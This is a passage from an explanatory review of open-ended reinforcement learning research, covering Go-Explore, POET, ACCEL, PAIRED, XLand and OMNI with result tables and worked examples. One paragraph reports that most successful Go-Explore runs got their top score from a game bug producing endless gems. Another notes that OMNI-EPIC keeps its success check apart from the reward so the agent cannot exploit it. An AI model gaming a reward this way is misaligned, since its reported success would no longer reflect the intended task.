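*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020; published in *Nature* in 2021) improved the method. The table gives mean scores. With "game knowledge", cells record facts such as the character's position and room instead of a shrunken screen.

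| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, 2019 | 43,763 | No reward found |
| Go-Explore, 2019, game knowledge | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| Go-Explore, 2020 | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, 2020, game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, 2020, game knowledge, no saved games | 97,728 | 20,093 |

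A simulated robot arm provides a cleaner test of returning first. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and got no reward until it succeeded. Go-Explore found ways to do this for all four shelves, and the trained networks succeeded in 99 percent of trials. An intrinsic-motivation method with the same definition of cells and 50 times as much experience found only a fraction of the cells. It never earned the reward, because it couldn't learn to grasp the object reliably. Both methods used the same cells to define what counted as new, so that definition can't explain the difference.

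### The dispute over saved games

Uber announced Go-Explore's first results in November 2018, before there was a paper, and claimed that it had solved Montezuma's Revenge. The next day, Irpan (2018) objected in *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore* that the tests left out "sticky actions", a standard source of randomness in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action. He thought Uber could fix this easily. His main complaint was that the program could load any earlier situation, while the algorithms it had beaten had to play their way back. Researchers use these games to develop methods for problems where reloading is impossible, so he thought the result needed a major caveat.

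He also doubted that adding randomness later would work. For example, an archer might be able to aim at a tiny target worth 100 points or a large one worth 50. Without wind, the search always picks the tiny target. The second phase, which adds the wind, then has to teach the archer to hit the tiny target in a gale, when the large one would have been the better choice.

In updates to their announcement, *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) replied that robots mostly train in simulators anyway, and that what matters is whether the finished agent can cope with randomness. They retrained with sticky actions and, with game knowledge, averaged 281,264 on Montezuma's Revenge. The 2019 paper nevertheless acknowledges a problem much like the archery one. A program that can replay a lucky dash across a busy highway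 will choose it over the longer route across a bridge, and later training cannot make the dash safe.

The version without saved games answers much of Irpan's complaint. It trains a network to travel back to a chosen cell while the game is random throughout, and it still beat the earlier algorithms and the human average on both games. The archive evidently works without saved games, but they help a lot. This version scored far lower than the one that used them, though its scores were still rising when training stopped. A robot in a real building can't reload a saved state, but a system that produces programs or proofs can open an exact copy of any earlier result.

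### Choices in building an archive

Anyone who builds an archive has to settle the same few questions, and the methods so far answer them differently.

| Choice | Novelty search | MAP-Elites | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to store | Behaviours that were new when they appeared | The best solution in each cell | The best route to each cell, with a saved game if possible |
| What counts as similar | A short distance between behaviours | The same cell | The same shrunken screen, or the same position and room |
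| What to discard | Candidates below the novelty threshold | Solutions that don't beat the occupant | Routes that score lower, or are longer with the same score |
| Where to start next | The most novel candidates | Any elite, with equal chances | Any cell, with better chances for promising ones |
| Cost of placing a result | Grows with the number of stored behaviours | One lookup | One lookup |

Similarity is the hardest of these to get right. If cells are too broad, the program merges situations that need different actions. Pitfall has rooms that look identical, which is probably why the 2019 version found 22 rooms there and no treasure. If cells are too narrow, the archive fills with near-copies. With 16 shades of grey instead of eight, the program reached 30 rooms and then ran out of memory. The 2020 version readjusts how it shrinks screens as it plays. It samples recent screens and looks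 for a setting that spreads them evenly over roughly the right number of cells.

A grid also grows very quickly with the number of features. Six features with five values each gave the robot 15,625 cells, and twelve would give 244 million. Mouret describes an alternative that divides the space into irregular regions, so the user can set the number of regions in advance. Lookups are fast, but tests can still be slow, and MAP-Elites needs many of them. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) combines MAP-Elites with a surrogate, a model that predicts how a design would score, so that it needs fewer real tests.

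Discarding by score can bring deception back on a small scale, because the lower-scoring entry removed from a cell may have been the better stepping stone. The score may also reward the wrong thing. Of the 57 runs in which the 2019 version solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge from shrunken screens, 51 got their highest score from a bug that produces endless gems. The researchers had to filter those routes out before training.

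The basic loop has changed little since 2015. According to *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, most methods still share it and differ only in how they vary the parent. Much recent work tries instead to automate the choice of features. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which is about archives of sounds, describes drawbacks of the usual options: features chosen by hand require expertise and may miss important relationships, while a trained classifier can pass on the biases of its data. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) stresses that the variety has to be in behaviour, so varying the solutions themselves is not enough.

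*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) derives the features from what an agent does. The program records how often an agent visits each situation and what it does there, turns this into a long list of numbers, and compresses the list to the few dimensions that best separate one agent's behaviour from another's. Those dimensions become the axes of the archive. The paper proves that distances between the uncompressed lists approach a standard measure of the true difference in behaviour as the lists get longer and the program watches more attempts. In several simulated movement tasks, the method found varied behaviours without hand-made features. However, the proof only concerns how different two agents are, and a large difference may not be interesting. *Intelligent Go-Explore* uses a foundation model to judge what is interesting when deciding which situations to save and where to explore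 next.

Better features can't add anything to the environment. Given game knowledge, the 2019 version of Go-Explore found all 255 rooms of Pitfall and stopped finding new cells after about 2 billion frames. It found higher-scoring routes to known cells for another billion frames, and then the scores stopped rising too.

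## Can an algorithm invent the problems it learns from?

An agent learns only what its world gives it a reason to practise, so every fixed world limits what an agent can learn, as Pitfall's 255 rooms did for Go-Explore.

Self-play moves the limit further away. A program that plays Go against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so its games get harder as it improves. But it still learns only Go. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argue that no amount of self-play in a fixed task will produce an AI that can write poetry, discuss philosophy and invent mathematics. They conclude that the environment has to change too, eventually including the reward rule.

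This is right about Go, where nothing a player does involves language, but it may not be true of every fixed world. The laws of physics stayed the same while life evolved, yet organisms kept meeting new problems because other organisms created them. A rich enough simulated world might work the same way, as the artificial life researchers hoped. Wang and colleagues took a more direct approach and wrote an algorithm that generates the problems itself.

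If people wrote new tasks by hand, they would have to keep adjusting them to the agent's current ability, because an agent learns little from a task that is far too easy or far too hard. They would also have to guess which tasks are stepping stones to later ones.

### Mazes that evolve with their solvers

POET's main predecessor is an experiment by Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, who evolved mazes and maze-solving neural networks at the same time. In nature the minimal criterion, the test for having offspring, is simply to survive long enough to reproduce. Brant and Stanley made each population the other's test:

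- A solver may reproduce if it solves at least one maze.
- A maze may reproduce if at least one solver solves it.

Suppose a solver gets through a simple maze, so both qualify to have offspring. One of the maze's offspring has an added wall that blocks the old route. The original solver fails in this new maze, but one of its mutated offspring happens to turn the other way and gets through. The new maze and the new solver both qualify, and the next mutations start from them. If a mutation closes off the exit, no solver can get through, so that maze has no offspring.

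A single run produced a broad range of increasingly complex mazes, along with solvers for them. Brant and Stanley never measured novelty, so they didn't have to choose how to describe behaviour, a choice that had mattered a great deal in novelty search.

Wang and colleagues point out two weaknesses. Once a solver reaches the exit, nothing rewards it for getting there faster, so the method finds solutions but doesn't improve them. The program also deletes any new maze that no existing solver can solve, even if one of them could have learned to with a little practice. The mazes therefore get harder only by chance and in small steps.

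### How POET works

POET gives its agents that practice. Each agent controls a two-legged walker with a motor in each hip and knee, in a two-dimensional simulation viewed from the side. Ten rangefinders measure the terrain ahead, and 14 other readings describe the walker's posture and movement. The agent's neural network has two hidden layers of 40 neurons each and turns these 24 numbers into four motor commands. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting and for using its motors, and loses 100 if it falls, which also ends the attempt. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved if the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

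A few numbers describe each course: the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the height and number of the stairs, and the roughness of the ground. This is the environment encoding, the format in which POET describes environments, and it fixes which environments can exist. POET pairs every course with its own agent. It starts with one flat course and an agent with random weights, and then runs this loop:

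1. Find the courses whose agents score at least 200. These are the parents.
2. Copy the parents and randomly change some of their numbers, until there are 512 new courses. Each new course gets a copy of its parent's agent.
3. Keep the new courses on which that agent scores between 50 and 300. The rest are too hard or too easy for now.
4. Rank these by novelty, which is the mean distance between a course's numbers and those of the five most similar courses, past or present.
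5. Starting with the most novel, try the agents from all the other courses on the new one, give it the best agent, and check the 50–300 rule again. Admit courses until the quota is full. If there are now too many active courses, retire the oldest.
6. Train every agent a little on its own course.
7. At regular intervals, test every agent on every other course, both as it is and after one step of training there. If a visitor beats the resident agent, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

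Training and transfers happen more often than new courses. In a later version, POET tried transfers every 25 iterations and generated courses every 150.

For example, suppose an agent scores 250 on a course with low stumps, and POET makes three variants. The agent scores 310 on the first, which has even lower stumps, so POET discards it as too easy. It scores only 20 on the second, where a high stump stops it, so POET discards that one as too hard. On the third, it scores 140, clearing several stumps before falling at a taller one. POET keeps this course and starts training an agent on it, whereas Brant and Stanley's method would delete it because no agent has solved it yet.

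The training method is an evolution strategy. It makes 512 copies of the agent's network, adds random noise to the weights of each, and lets every copy try the course. Then it moves the original weights towards those of the copies that did well. Let εᵢ be the noise in copy i, σ the size of the noise and Eᵢ the copy's score. The change in the weights is

α × (E₁ε₁ + … + Eₙεₙ) / (nσ),

where n is 512 and α controls how large a step to take. If copies with a higher value for one weight tend to score better, that weight goes up. In practice, the program uses the copies' ranks instead of their raw scores, so that a few extreme results don't dominate the sum. This is an ordinary goal-driven search, and deception can trap it.

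### Courses that direct training could not solve

Wang and colleagues used the same evolution strategy to train new agents from scratch on five courses that POET had created and solved. They made five attempts at each course, with up to 16,000 training steps per attempt.

| Course made by POET | Best score in five direct attempts (230 needed) |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough hillsides | 39.6 |
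| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very steep stairs | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 |

Agents lose 100 points for a fall, so the new ones learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stop. One lowered a foot to the bottom of a gap and balanced there until time ran out. They could only have learned to jump by first falling many times and losing points each time.

For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues also built a direct-path curriculum, which trained an agent on easier courses first. The agent began on flat ground. Whenever it scored 200, the program gave it a slightly harder course, in which each obstacle setting either stayed the same or moved one step towards its value in the target course. Each attempt got as many training steps as POET had used on the target course and its direct ancestors.

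The targets were 18 courses from three POET runs, with five attempts at each. A target was "challenging" if it met one of three conditions, "very challenging" if it met two and "extremely challenging" if it met all three: a maximum stump height of at least 2.4, a maximum gap width of at least 6, and a roughness of at least 4.5. The corresponding values in the standard hard version of this walking task are 2, 3 and 1. The curriculum often worked for the challenging targets but failed for the two harder grades. The distance between the target and the closest course solved with the curriculum also grew with each grade.

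POET also trains on a series of increasingly hard courses, but differs mainly in following many series at once and moving agents between them. These transfers are a form of goal switching. The half-kneeling walker that Heaven described improved this way. It shuffled across the original flat course, and at iteration 400 POET moved a copy to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping. Over several hundred iterations, the copy learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET tried the copy on the flat course, where it beat the shuffler and replaced it. With further training there, it reached 349 points. When the researchers switched off transfers and trained the shuffler for 3,000 iterations, it reached 309 points and never stood up.

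Under a direct curriculum, there would be no reason to send an agent back from stumps to flat ground, since the flat course already counted as solved. To measure how much such transfers matter overall, Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times without them. None of these runs solved an extremely challenging course, whereas every normal run solved some. This is the best evidence in the paper for keeping many stepping stones, because the two versions generate and train on courses in the same way and differ only in whether agents can move between courses.

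The frequency of transfers is weaker evidence, because many of the visiting agents that replaced residents were probably lucky. In each normal run, POET tested visitors about 19,000 times, and around half of these tests ended with a replacement. A year later the team required a visitor to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a step of training. The share of tests that ended with a replacement fell from 50 to 22 percent, and POET produced courses of the same variety and difficulty with about 80 percent as much computation as before.

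### Comparing courses by how they rank agents

The first POET could create only courses made of stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. It encoded each course as a few numbers and measured novelty with those same numbers. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced both the encoding and the measure of novelty.

In the new encoding, a small neural network generates each course by taking a horizontal position and returning the height of the ground there, much as Picbreeder's networks turned a pixel's position into its brightness. These networks also evolve by NEAT, so the first courses are flat or gently sloping, and later ones can develop cliffs, spikes and small irregularities. In principle, a large enough network can describe any landscape.

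Such courses have no stump height or gap width to compare. Comparing the networks directly wouldn't help much either, because quite different networks can draw nearly the same ground. Wang and colleagues therefore compare courses by how they rank the agents. If a new course changes which agents do best, it probably requires something different from them. The measure is called PATA-EC, for Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization, and POET calculates it in four steps:

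1. Test all current and archived agents on the course.
2. Raise very low scores to a lower limit and cut very high scores to an upper limit. An agent that fails at once and one that fails a moment later are equally useless there, so the difference shouldn't count.
3. Replace the scores with ranks.
4. Rescale the ranks to run from −0.5 for the worst agent to 0.5 for the best.

This example has five agents and three courses, with limits of 50 and 300. Agent E walks with one leg raised. Each cell gives the score, then the rescaled rank.

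| Agent | Flat ground | Rough ground | Stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 320 → 0.5 | 240 → 0.5 | 180 → 0.25 |
| B | 250 → 0.25 | 200 → 0.25 | 140 → 0 |
| C | 210 → 0 | 160 → 0 | 100 → −0.25 |
| D | 150 → −0.25 | 110 → −0.25 | 30 → −0.5 |
| E | 90 → −0.5 | 60 → −0.5 | 230 → 0.5 |

The distance between two courses is the straight-line distance between their columns of ranks. Rough ground is harder than flat ground for all five agents, but they rank in the same order on both, so the distance is 0 and POET does not count rough ground as new. On the stumps, E's raised leg is an advantage. E moves up by 1 and the other four agents move down by 0.25 each, so the distance from flat ground is √(4 × 0.25² + 1²), or about 1.12. A course's novelty is again its mean distance to the five nearest courses.

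Nothing in this calculation refers to walking, so it should also work for mazes or games, but it needs varied agents. If they all walked the same way, a new kind of obstacle might leave their order unchanged, and POET would overlook it. On the old courses with stumps and gaps, POET also needed 82 percent more training steps with PATA-EC to reach the same variety and difficulty as with the hand-made measure. The extra training seems reasonable, since the hand-made measure was designed for those courses and couldn't work on the new ones.

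### Counting new problems

To compare the two versions, Wang and colleagues introduced a count called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when POET creates it, judged against every agent the run has produced so far, and if some agent later solves it. The first condition rules out courses that old agents can already handle, and the second rules out impossible ones.

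They ran each version five times. At first the counts rose at about the same rate. The original POET's count then levelled off at around 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET's slowed a little after 30,000 but was still rising when the runs stopped at 60,000. Wang and colleagues put the slowdown down to harder courses, because agents need more training on them before POET can use them as parents, though they didn't publish the data for this.

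They think the original version plateaued because it ran out of new combinations of stumps, gaps and roughness. This is plausible, but the new version differed in its encoding, novelty measure and transfer rule all at once. They tested the last two separately on the old courses, measuring difficulty and the amount of computation, and reported no ANNECS curve for the new algorithm with the old encoding. So the experiment shows that the three changes together let the algorithm keep producing new courses and solving them for longer, but not how much each change contributes.

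ANNECS also depends on how narrow the agents are. When the researchers tested the agents from the first 80 courses of one run on all 80, no agent could solve most of them. Agents from later courses often failed on earlier ones, too. A new course may therefore count as a new problem because no existing agent can cope with a modest change in terrain. A single capable walker might find many of these courses too easy. A rising count shows that POET keeps giving its own agents something to learn, which is less than the formal definitions of open-endedness require.

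Wang and colleagues also repeated the test against direct training. From each of the five Enhanced POET runs they took three courses, one solved early, one in the middle and one late, choosing the course with the lowest initial score in each part of the run. They trained new agents on each of these 15 targets with four methods, five times per method, for 300 attempts in all. Each method used either an evolution strategy or PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and trained agents either on the target itself or on a curriculum that started with flat ground and raised the landscape to its full height in steps of 2 percent.

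The controls solved some of the early courses, but they did much worse than POET on the middle ones and failed on the late ones. POET trains its agents with the same evolution strategy, so the strategy can solve the late courses when it starts from the right agent.

### How strong the controls were

The second set of controls was better than the first. PPO works quite differently from an evolution strategy, so the failures don't come from one weak training method. The researchers tuned PPO's settings on three of the target courses. They also gave it as much simulated time as POET had used, including the time POET had spent on a course's ancestors and on transfers into them.

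But a POET run takes far more computation than the path to any one course. A 2019 run trained up to 20 agents at each of 25,200 iterations, or roughly 500,000 training steps, and took about 10 days on 256 processor cores. An Enhanced POET run had 40 active courses and took about 12 days on 750 cores, which would be about 25 years on a single core. Someone who wanted an agent to cross just one of these courses could spend the same number of training steps on more restarts (about 30 of 16,000 steps each for the 2019 run, and up to 150 for an Enhanced POET run) or on a wide range of curricula. Five attempts per course can't rule out that one of these would work. It would produce only one solution, though, while POET produces many.

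None of the controls had a bonus for exploring, either. The agents that froze in front of gaps were stuck because falling was penalized so heavily, which is the kind of deception novelty search was invented to overcome. A search that rewarded new ways of moving might have got them across. The experiments show that ordinary training and a simple curriculum fail where POET succeeds, but they don't show whether other methods could succeed too.

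The choice of targets is another limit, and it resembles the problem with the Picbreeder comparison. The controls were tested only on targets that POET had already solved. Nobody tested whether POET could produce an agent to cross a course that a person had designed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a particular target. If a company needs a robot to climb one specific staircase, it can't tell from these results whether running POET would help.

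### Later experiments with the same walker

In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning*, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) reran Enhanced POET with 20 active courses instead of 40. The ANNECS count slowed after about 13,000 iterations, well before it did in the original experiment. They suspected that the agents' fixed neural networks were too small for the harder courses. A version with 20 neurons per hidden layer instead of 40 did much worse, which supports this explanation. They then used NEAT to let the networks grow, and the best version kept solving new courses at a steady rate.

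Size alone can't explain why the best version did better, though, because its networks had fewer neurons than the fixed ones for most of the run. That version also used a different training method and many more test runs. Each run of the experiment took between 50,000 and 200,000 processor hours, so Nasir and colleagues ran each method only twice, and the difference in the growth curves could partly be chance. The experiment does give some independent support for transfers, because versions with no transfers, or with random ones, did so poorly that the researchers stopped them early.

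*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents the most serious challenge to POET's design. Its method, ACCEL, also makes small changes to earlier courses and keeps the useful ones, but it trains a single agent on all of them instead of a population, with no transfers and no reward for novelty. It chooses courses by estimating regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. ACCEL runs on one graphics card. A run of 30,000 training updates used about 2 billion simulated steps, less than half a percent of what POET used in 2019.

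In a longer test with the 2019 encoding, a growing share of ACCEL's stored courses were extremely challenging by POET's definition. POET without transfers had never solved a course that hard. This suggests that an algorithm can generate very hard courses without many separate lines of agents, as long as it builds new courses from earlier ones and keeps them near the limit of the agent's ability.

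ACCEL's agents usually failed on newly generated extremely challenging courses. They succeeded 12 percent of the time, compared with 1 or 2 percent for two other methods that choose training courses automatically. Parker-Holder and colleagues also rebuilt six extremely challenging courses from the settings POET had published. Success rates on these were low, although nine of ten agents solved at least one of the six at least once in 100 tries.

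They call this comparison imperfect, and the imperfection favours POET. It stores the random seed of each course, so its agent can practise on the same stumps and gaps every time, while ACCEL's agents faced a new arrangement on each attempt. An agent that has learned one fixed course may have learned little about jumping gaps in general. The results fit a trade-off in which POET's specialists get further on single courses and ACCEL's generalist copes with more of them. The generalist seems closer to the aim of generally capable AI, but neither experiment tests whether a generalist would eventually get stuck without the specialists' discoveries.

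Most of this later work still uses the same walker. *TRACED* (2025), for example, trains a single agent by a related method and reports that 10,000 updates took about 36 hours, compared with 33 for ACCEL. Nasir and colleagues list projects that applied POET's approach to two-dimensional video games, three-dimensional movement and the design of robot bodies.

### Running out of obstacle courses

Wang and colleagues expect Enhanced POET to stop finding new problems eventually. The walker's fixed body limits how wide a gap it can jump and how steep a cliff it can climb. Once POET has tried every kind of terrain the walker can physically cross, the ANNECS count will level off. The researchers attribute this to the obstacle courses and describe the algorithm itself as "arguably unbounded".

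The second half of that is hard to test. We could only tell that an algorithm has no limit of its own by running it in a world that doesn't run out of new problems first, and nobody has done that with POET. The algorithm may well have limits too. Nasir and colleagues' results suggest that the size of the agents' networks may be one, and the amount of computation is another. Testing every agent on every course takes 1,600 pairings with 40 of each, but a million with a thousand of each. PATA-EC adds to the computation because it also needs scores from the archived agents.

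With the new encoding, a neural network can draw endless landscapes, but the task is always to walk from left to right, and the scoring rule never changes. Wang and colleagues' argument about Go implies that an agent trained only on such courses won't learn to write a poem. In 2019 they suggested encoding the scoring rule as well and letting it evolve along with the terrain. Later systems have a language model write the whole environment, including its scoring rule, as a computer program.

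## How can a system tell which new tasks are interesting?

A system that can generate almost any task will mostly generate ones that aren't worth learning. Score limits like POET's remove most of the tasks that are impossible, or too easy or too hard for the current agent. It is harder to filter out tasks that the agent could learn but that would teach it almost nothing. In *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Clune gives the example of memorising pi to 2 decimal places, then to 17, then to 39. Each task is new and learnable, and a system could keep generating others like it forever.

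Formulas for novelty fail in similar ways. An agent rewarded for seeing new things can sit in front of a television showing static, because every frame is new. One rewarded for new movements can twitch endlessly. Clune says the most important problem in the field is how to recognise automatically what is interesting.

### Learning progress and regret

Some measures pick out useful tasks without any human judgement. One is learning progress, which is how fast an agent is currently improving on a task. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, adapted a version that Kanitscheider and colleagues had developed for the video game Minecraft. It works like this:

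1. Test the agent on each task at regular intervals and record its success rate.
2. Keep a running average of these rates that gives more weight to recent tests.
3. Smooth that average a second time, to get one that changes more slowly.
4. Take the difference between the two averages, ignoring its sign. Train more often on tasks where it is large.

In this example, each average moves halfway towards its newest input after every test.

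| Task | Earlier success rate | Last two tests | Fast average | Slow average | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 0 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Mastered | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Being forgotten | 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Because the measure ignores whether progress is positive or negative, the agent also returns to skills it is losing. Zhang and colleagues give more weight to progress on tasks with low success rates, which are more likely to be new to the agent, and correct for how often the agent would succeed by acting at random.

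The other common measure is regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. Nobody knows the best possible score in a newly generated maze, so *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) estimates it with a second agent. Its method, PAIRED, trains three neural networks. The adversary builds a maze, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve it. The adversary and the antagonist earn the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, so they do best in mazes that only the antagonist can solve.

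Suppose an agent scores more the sooner it reaches the goal:

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short detour | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long detour | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze and the most reward for the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns short detours, the adversary has to build longer ones. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the two sides play perfectly against each other, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. They acknowledge that training several networks together may never reach that point.

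The agents trained by each method had 50 attempts at test mazes that a person had designed. PAIRED's agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40 percent of attempts and a harder one in 18 percent. Agents trained with an adversary whose only aim was to make them fail solved Labyrinth in 10 percent of attempts and never solved the harder maze. Agents trained on randomly placed obstacles solved neither.

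ACCEL, the single-agent alternative to POET, edits stored mazes with high estimated regret and doesn't need an adversary. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* reports that ACCEL's agents succeeded 53 percent of the time in mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, much larger than those in training, compared with 25 percent for a method that stored high-regret mazes but never edited them. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, a strategy that works in any maze without loops.

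A task can have high regret because of luck rather than difficulty. PAIRED calculates regret by subtracting the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score, so a task that depends on a coin toss can keep a regret of about a half however long both agents train. Learning progress is a better measure in this case because neither agent's success rate on a coin toss improves.

But learning progress and regret are limited because they describe one agent on one task, without comparing the task with what the agent has learned before. For example, an agent memorising pi would show good learning progress on every new batch of digits. The ACCEL paper acknowledges that larger spaces of environments may need an extra mechanism to keep the tasks diverse.

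### XLand and AdA

The largest tests of automatic task selection come from DeepMind. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a space of three-dimensional games. Each task combines a world, a goal for every player and the behaviour of the other players. The program builds goals from simple relations such as "near", "on", "see" and "hold". In hide and seek, for example, the seeker earns a point for every moment it sees the hider, and the hider earns a point for every moment it stays unseen.

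A proposed task had to pass three tests before an agent trained on it:

- The agent seldom gets a high score already.
- The agent usually does better than a player that acts at random, so its actions make a difference.
- The random player does badly.

The program estimated these from ten attempts by each player. During training, it also adjusted the thresholds by copying them, with small changes, from the agents that were doing best. The final agent scored some points on every task held out of training that a human could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. This is a weak test, since a game lasts 900 steps and each step can earn a point. Stooke and colleagues found that choosing tasks this way was particularly important, and that training on a fixed mix of tasks did not succeed.

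*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) made the games less predictable. DeepMind's researchers added rules that change what objects do. For example, one rule replaces a yellow sphere and a black cube with a new object when they touch. The agent, AdA, often can't see the rules and has to discover them by experiment. It gets several tries at a task and remembers the earlier ones, but its weights stay fixed during the test.

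The researchers generated 25 billion training tasks by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. They compared choosing tasks at random, filtering them much as XLand did, and drawing them from an archive of those with the highest estimated regret. The filter and the archive both did far better than random choice, and the archive did best, especially when the agent had many tries. The selected tasks grew more complex during training, although neither method rewarded complexity. An agent trained on all 25 billion tasks did better on new ones than an agent of the same size trained on 200 million.

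On 30 new hand-designed tasks, AdA improved from one try to the next about as quickly as human players. One exception was a task in which the player had to use one object as a tool to move another. People solved it, but AdA did not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, according to the paper.

These agents became quite general without any measure of what is interesting, probably partly because people had already made many of those judgements when they chose XLand's objects, relations and rules. Almost any random combination of them makes some kind of game. Those choices also determined what the agents would never practise, as the tool task shows.

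### OMNI and the model of interestingness

Zhang and colleagues wanted to search larger spaces that still contain the dull tasks. They argued that foundation models have already learned what people find interesting, because their training data contain so much writing about what is worth doing. Their system, OMNI, therefore uses a language model to judge which new tasks are interesting. They call a foundation model used this way a model of interestingness.

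OMNI first gives each task a weight based on learning progress. The language model then gets a prompt with four main parts:

- an instruction that the agent should "learn as many interestingly different skills as possible"
- a description of the environment and its objects
- the tasks the agent already does well
- the tasks to judge

OMNI asks a language model which tasks are boring, using a prompt that includes a few worked examples, and multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. Suppose learning progress gives collecting seven pieces of wood a weight of 0.6 and making a stone pickaxe a weight of 0.2. With those weights alone, the agent would practise collecting wood 75 percent of the time. If the model judges only the wood task boring, its weight falls to 0.0006 and the pickaxe gets 99.7 percent of the practice.

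The first test used Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues treated 15 of the game's own tasks as interesting. They added 90 boring ones, such as collecting anything from two to ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that always counted as failures. The second test used BabyAI, a grid of small rooms. In its 1,364 tasks, the agent follows up to five instructions in a row, such as opening a door and then picking up a ball.

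The third was AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, where GPT-4 proposed tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't pick up the apple or open the fridge. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. Slicing the potato seems ambitious for this agent, but a poor suggestion does limited harm because the agent spends little time practicing tasks on which it never improves.

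The researchers ran every method ten times in each domain, and the table gives the median number of tasks learned. A task counted as learned when its success rate reached 20 percent in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60 percent in the kitchen.

| Test | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
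| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI's agents learned more of the boring tasks too, even though they rarely practised them. This is probably because an agent that can collect wood can also collect it several times.

The Crafter results are the clearest evidence that the language model's judgement helps, because OMNI and the method using learning progress alone had the same list of tasks. In the kitchen, the other two methods drew on random tasks of up to ten steps, most of which were too hard. GPT-4 proposed tasks that were meant to be learnable as well as interesting, so much of its advantage there may come from choosing easier tasks. The count also included only tasks that had come up in training, which favours a method that proposes achievable ones.

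Zhang and colleagues tested the language model's judgements in Crafter and BabyAI by replacing the model with an oracle they had built. OMNI did almost as well as the oracle version. OMNI also worked when the boring tasks were combinations of other tasks, or the same task in different words, such as gathering wood instead of collecting it. But the researchers had planted these kinds of repetition and could easily define them. The experiments show that a language model can recognise near-duplicates from a description, which is easier than recognising a promising stepping stone.

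### OMNI-EPIC writes its own environments

OMNI could invent tasks in the kitchen but couldn't change the kitchen. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had foundation models write the environments as well. The system starts with three task descriptions and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random task from the archive and retrieve the tasks most similar to it, including failures.
2. Give these to a language model, which describes a new task that should be interesting and learnable.
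3. Have a language model turn the description into a Python program. The program builds the world, updates it as the agent acts, calculates the reward and decides when an attempt ends. If the program doesn't run, return the error messages to the model, up to five times.
4. Retrieve the archived tasks closest to the new one and ask a second model of interestingness whether the new task adds anything. If it doesn't, discard the task.
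5. Copy the agent from the most similar task already solved and train the copy on the new one.
6. Check for success with a separate piece of code. If the agent failed, have the model revise the environment and try again, up to a limit. Store the task as a success or a failure.

The second check is needed because a language model can't process the whole archive at once. Faldor and colleagues compare the process to a researcher getting an idea from a few papers, then searching the literature to see whether it is new. The success check is separate from the reward, so the agent can't learn to exploit it.

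The agent, a simulated robot modelled on R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, could drive forwards or backwards, turn either way, jump or do nothing. In one run, it had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the system proposed a bridge with both. The robot started from what it had learned on the moving segments and crossed the new bridge. It failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and later tasks with platforms involved no pushing. After the robot failed on a course full of obstacles, the system made a version with fewer. The robot solved 16 tasks in this run and failed at 6, and the model rejected one other task as uninteresting.

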